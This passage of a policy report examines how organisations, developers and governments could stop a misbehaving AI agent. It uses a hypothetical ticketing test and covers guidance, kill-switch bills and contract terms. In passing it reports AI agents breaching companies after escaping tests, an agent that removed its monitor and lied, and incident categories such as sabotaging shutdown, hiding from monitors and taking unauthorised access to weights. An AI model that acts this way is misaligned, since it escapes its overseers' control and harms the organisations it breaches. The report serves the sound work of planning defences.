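The practices are voluntary, although NSA "strongly" encourages all organisations using SI to adopt them. The lawyer who summarised them for National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably. If she is right, a vendor that is sued might find it harder to justify having had no way to stop A.

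NIST is planning further guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and the AI supply chain. Participants in its May workshop stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Australian and British guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers higher-risk tests, such as those where agents can run code or use credentials, or where the evaluator has reduced a model's safeguards. ASD advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

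This suits the operator, which can isolate its systems without changing A. But none of the key actions ASD lists covers stopping an agent that another company hosts. The publication also excludes production environments, the live systems in which agents do real work. If A escaped from the mock help desk and reached a real one, the publication would cover the operator's side of the incident but not how the real help desk should defend itself. It is guidance, so it doesn't oblige the vendor to help.

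In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised planning for how to cut agents off from their models, according to Gulf News. A's connection to its model runs from the vendor's server to the model provider, so the operator can follow this advice only by arranging the interruption with the vendor or the provider. The centre's recommendation doesn't oblige either company to agree.

### Bills in the US Congress

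Under the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), companies that develop the most powerful AI systems would have to be able to slow, pause or switch off those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains what this would involve. A company would have to be able to do all of the following:

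- stop a model from processing new requests
- end or restrict users' access and block suspicious accounts
- reduce the system's computing power
- disable individual capabilities
- shut the model down completely

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order such measures after a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. DHS could also act if unintended conduct by an AI system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Each order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so DHS might begin by limiting access.

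The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives DHS no switch or direct access to developers' servers. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then check this through audits or inspections.

The bill would cover only developers whose system cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, which is less than even the lower maximum.

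The bill would do little for the ticketing test. A's vendor probably wouldn't meet the thresholds, although its model provider might. Even then, DHS could order a shutdown, but the operator could still only ask for one.

The bill also has an exception for tests. Broadband Breakfast reports that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The sponsors cited the breach at Hugging Face when they introduced the bill, but that breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, so DHS might have had no power to order a shutdown in that case. A lawyer could argue that an agent which breaks into another company has left structured testing, but the bill still wouldn't cover an unreleased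 model.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to DHS, but all the actions that Hugging Face recovered took place within five days. Unless DHS heard of such an attack some other way, its order could arrive after the attack had ended.

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

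Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, the bill would give the Pentagon's biggest AI suppliers 72 hours to report any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security. It would not require them to halt an agent. The bill has gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in the Senate on 21 July, would not require a shutdown either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would establish a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

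States might impose their own duties, but Congress could limit their power to do so. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states in its original form from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast, but no revised text had appeared by 26 November.

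### Should developers hold the switch?

Lieu argues that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*). Several AI safety groups support his bill.

A developer's switch has an advantage over refusal at a boundary when an agent has many targets, because refusal protects only the organisation that refuses. If an agent tried to sign in to 2,250 companies, as the attackers in the ConnectWise case did, each company would have to refuse it separately, whereas the developer could cut off its model once. Some targets would also fail to notice the agent, as two of the three organisations did in Anthropic's incidents.

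One objection to developer-held switches is that a company that can cut off a model for everyone may have to do so on a government's orders, even for reasons unrelated to a misbehaving agent. In 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, though it has since lifted the restrictions. ASD and the Australian Institute of Company Directors have advised boards to treat foreign control of their AI providers as a cyber risk in its own right. They gave no particular reason, but iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* points out that the advice followed the US restrictions. An Australian operator that relied on an American developer's switch couldn't order anyone to use it in an emergency, and could lose the model while its own test was running normally.

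Stopping a model can also disrupt the many customers who may depend on it. When ConnectWise suspended its compromised service, its customers temporarily lost the ability to back up and restore data. The business software company ServiceNow instead favours a graduated response guided by risk, the agent's permissions and the business processes the agent supports (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). The House bill takes a similar approach, and developers might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

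A graduated response lets the agent keep acting in limited ways while people decide whether to restrict it further. The ticketing operator has no reason to accept that, because no real customer depends on A. The vendor may have good reason to accept it if it runs the same agent for a hospital. A switch that ends a single run would suit both better than one that turns off the model.

A developer's switch also doesn't affect downloaded weights, programs already running or accounts an agent has created. B may use a different developer's model. The House bill would probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights, because according to Anadolu a covered company must operate the system and offer it through an API or hosted service. And a developer may have trouble finding its own agents, as OpenAI did when it took ten days to shut down the last of them.

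The alternative is local control, in which each organisation controls access to its own systems. Mitiga's co-founder recommends in TechRadar that organisations give every agent its own narrow, short-lived credential, because they can revoke it themselves. Homeland Security Newswire recommends giving agents no access until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. Local refusal works whatever model an agent uses and wherever its developer is based. But every organisation has to detect the agent itself, and small ones may have nobody watching at night. An agent that one organisation refuses can also try another.

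The ticketing operator has to put local control first, because it is the only switch the operator can test and use alone. The developer's switch could still stop work that the operator can't reach, but the operator should design the test assuming that this switch will work late or not at all.

### What to put in the contract

A contract can create duties that the guidance and the bills don't. Participants in NIST's May workshop said contracts need stronger provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber supply chain risk management* includes a control under which suppliers and customers document who is responsible for which part of security. For the ticketing test, that document should name who ends A's process, who revokes each of its credentials and who contacts the second company.

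The operator could also ask for these terms. The figures are examples.

| Term | What the vendor would agree to |
|---|---|
| Stop contact | A person on duty throughout the test who can end A without asking anyone else |
| Response time | A's process ends within 15 minutes of the operator's call |
| Onward delegation | A may use B, but no further agent without the operator's written consent |
| Logs | The vendor keeps records of A's actions, tasks and credentials for 180 days and gives the operator copies |
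| Notification | The vendor tells the operator within 24 hours of learning that A exceeded its limits, even after the test |

The contract should require the stop contact to act as soon as the operator asks, without proof that A has done anything wrong. The contact and the operator can discuss the reasons afterwards. The vendor may worry that a mistaken order will hurt its business, so the operator can offer to limit its orders to agents working on the test. The contract should also specify how the vendor will verify that a call comes from the operator.

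The response time should run from the operator's call until A's process ends. If it ran only until the vendor replied, an automatic email would meet the requirement. Delays can add up along a chain. If the vendor, the second company and the third company each take 15 minutes, and each calls the next only after finishing its own work, C keeps running for 45 minutes. At 2 actions a second, that allows 5,400 actions. If the operator can call all three at once, C stops after 15 minutes and 1,800 actions.

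The operator usually has no contract with the second and third companies, so it can't enforce these terms against them. But it can require the vendor to get the same terms from any company the vendor delegates to, and to provide a direct contact there. If B's company won't agree, the vendor has to leave B out or ask the operator to accept the risk.

In a further clause, the vendor could authorise its model provider and hosting company to act on the operator's request if the vendor hasn't answered within the 15 minutes. Those companies would then have their customer's permission, rather than just a stranger's complaint. Large providers may refuse to make this arrangement for one test, so the operator should check before relying on it.

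Logs have to be kept long enough to allow for slow discovery. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a system there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. An organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save the evidence in the first case, and would have deleted it about a month before the confirmation in the second. Keeping logs longer can conflict with privacy rules, but this matters less when the customers are invented.

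Other clauses can undermine these terms. A standard confidentiality clause, for example, might stop the vendor from giving A's transcripts to a company that A had harmed. National Law Review advises companies to review their provisions on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity together. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, can pay for repairs after A has caused damage, but it doesn't oblige anyone to respond when asked to stop A.

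The operator can enforce one condition without going to court. It can withhold the credential until the vendor passes a stand-down drill under these terms, which includes meeting the 15-minute deadline. If the vendor rejects the terms, the operator can ask for a copy of A to run on its own machines, or limit the test to what it would let A do with nobody at the vendor available to stop it.
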